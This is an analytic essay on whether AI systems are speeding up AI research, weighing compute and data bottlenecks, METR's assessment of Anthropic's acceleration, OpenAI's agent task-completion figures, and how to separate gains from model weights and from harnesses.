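One of the main disputes is over how much limited computing would slow improvement. More copies of an AI researcher can run on existing chips, but their experiments need chips too. If the supply of computing for experiments doesn't grow, only the labour share of research effort grows, which is a third of the total, and the condition for acceleration becomes r/3 > 1. With r estimated at 0.96, r/3 is 0.32, far too low. If researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all, adding AI researchers eventually stops helping, whatever the value of r. But better researchers might waste fewer experiments or learn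 more from small ones, in which case computing would hold them back less.

Time is another limit, because even a million AI researchers would have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing another that depends on its results. The simplest form of the model ignores this limit, so it can predict almost instant progress when the number of researchers jumps. It also treats better software mainly as more copies of the same researcher. A smarter researcher might be worth many copies, but nobody has good figures for how many.

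The second dispute is about data. Estimates of software progress include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. If most past gains came from data, adding more AI researchers might not repeat them, especially since a model that trains mainly on its own outputs risks model collapse.

History can't settle these disputes because data, computing, staff and algorithms all changed together. Experiments could separate their effects. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. It could train models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data. It could also test whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in the largest ones, although few organisations have enough chips for that.

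### Contact with real problems

Even if AI systems greatly speed up AI research, their abilities may improve unevenly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that general ability depends on slow, expensive contact with real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Reed starts from the observation that models get good at what they practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is what programmers produce at work. For most other work, it has descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work and of the results. A model trained on descriptions and advice is like a chess program trained on commentary instead of games. A method for learning more from each example doesn't help with work for which there are no examples.

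Reed thinks simulations can't fill this gap because much of the missing information doesn't exist yet. Customers reveal what they want only when a company offers them something. A laboratory cut off from the economy could keep raising its scores without knowing whether its models had become more useful. According to Reed, this already happens in software, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench fixes that automatic graders accept.

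One objection is that AI researchers could first invent a system that learns very quickly and then let it learn in the world. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. GPT-6.2 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 gives the objection some support, but those games respond immediately to every move. Reed's argument is also weaker for AI research, where a laboratory can measure many results directly. The argument gives more reason to doubt that progress will spread quickly to other kinds of work than to doubt that AI research will speed up.

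In the model above, contact with real problems could keep q high by supplying new information, but it would also make each round longer. The database agent can write a query for March renewals in seconds, but if the accounts department publishes its figures once a month, the agent has to wait until April to check whether the query was right.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, has argued that copies of one model could collect this experience in thousands of different jobs and combine what they learn, which human employees can't do. Ten thousand copies would gather 27 years of experience in a day. Patel calls the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and it wouldn't require AI systems to invent better algorithms for their successors.

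Pooling what the copies learn would require a reliable way to learn on the job and to merge the lessons. Notes don't yet offer one because context is limited, and retraining doesn't because models forget earlier learning. Pooling also increases how much the copies learn in each round, but it doesn't shorten the round. Ten thousand copies of the database agent would still have to wait for April, and many of them would learn the same thing.

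### Evidence from Anthropic

AI companies already use their own models in research, so their records can show whether progress has sped up. The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

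The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on the original index rose by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

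Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Doubling an index's growth doesn't necessarily double the growth in useful work, and many of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much of what people do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

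The cause of the faster progress is less certain than the speed-up itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate well because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

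In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to double. If computing power used to contribute a third, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

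Finding better software takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which leads Cotra to an estimate of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12, but such reports are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

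Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this reasoning leaves out growth in computing for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the acceleration, but the chips that test new ideas are a separate input. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose software progress has become three times as fast. If research computing hasn't grown faster than before, researchers must be getting 7.4 times as much done. If research computing has tripled as well, researchers need only triple their output, and the extra labour accounts for only 55% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more research computing once AI made its researchers more productive, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If this is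 right, further acceleration depends partly on the supply of chips.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But two periods are too few to tell a single jump in speed from the start of a continuing rise. The ratio of 1.9 between them looks like a q well above 1, but it doesn't show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's computing and staff were also growing.

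Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of automation, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

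Anthropic also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This figure measures Claude's share of the work, and the effect on speed could be much smaller or larger. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also sped up the work that people still lead.

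Anthropic's June 2026 post, *When AI builds itself*, concerns the shift towards AI systems that help to build their successors. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what Anthropic's figures for code output in the second quarter of 2026 imply about research speed. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work that had to keep pace with it. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as much code. A much larger increase would mean that AI had also sped up the other work, or that the extra code needed less of it. The second explanation is plausible, because a team might use AI-generated code to test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

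### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) groups its evidence into the resources that go into research, how researchers work and what they produce. The outputs include lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

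Success rates vary widely by kind of work, which the average does not show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, the agents would complete both only about 20% of the time, and a person would have to step in on the rest. Even rapid improvement at monitoring could raise that rate to at most 25%.

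These tests measure how often agents finish a task, not how much faster the research goes. Turning success on them into faster research is also expensive, since the heaviest users of coding agents spend up to $23,000 a day on them, according to Udinmwen. In a self-reinforcing process, each improvement must make later ones cheaper or more productive, so getting more output by spending more isn't enough.

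### Separating better weights from better harnesses

None of the company figures can separate the effect of better weights from the effect of better harnesses. AECI comes closest to measuring the weights, because it compares the scores of successive models. But those scores also depend on the harness, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Even if the index measured weights alone, it wouldn't show why they improved faster. The researchers who trained the newer models may have worked faster because they had a better Claude, better tools around it or both.

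Anthropic's 26% counts work led by Claude with whatever tools it had, so it reflects both the model and its tools. The rise from 23% to 46% for OpenAI's agents between March and October may also reflect changes to both the model and the harness.

A company could separate the effects of the model and the harness by testing all four combinations of an old and a new model with an old and a new harness. In an invented example, the old pair completes 23% of tasks and the new pair completes 46%. The old model completes 30% with the new harness, and the new model completes 35% with the old one. The new harness therefore adds 7 points to the old model but 11 to the new one, so part of the total gain comes from using the new model and new harness together.

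Zhao and colleagues ran the same six models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With two submissions per level, the models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. This 11.4-point gap is larger than the 9.7-point gap between the best and worst models in Hermes-Agent. Part of the difference between harnesses may come from Hermes-Agent using 1.9 times as many tokens, although its agents also reached more levels.

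A newer model wasn't always an improvement either. In Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30.7%. Comparing only the first and last models would suggest a steady gain from newer weights and hide the drop from 3.7 to 3.8.
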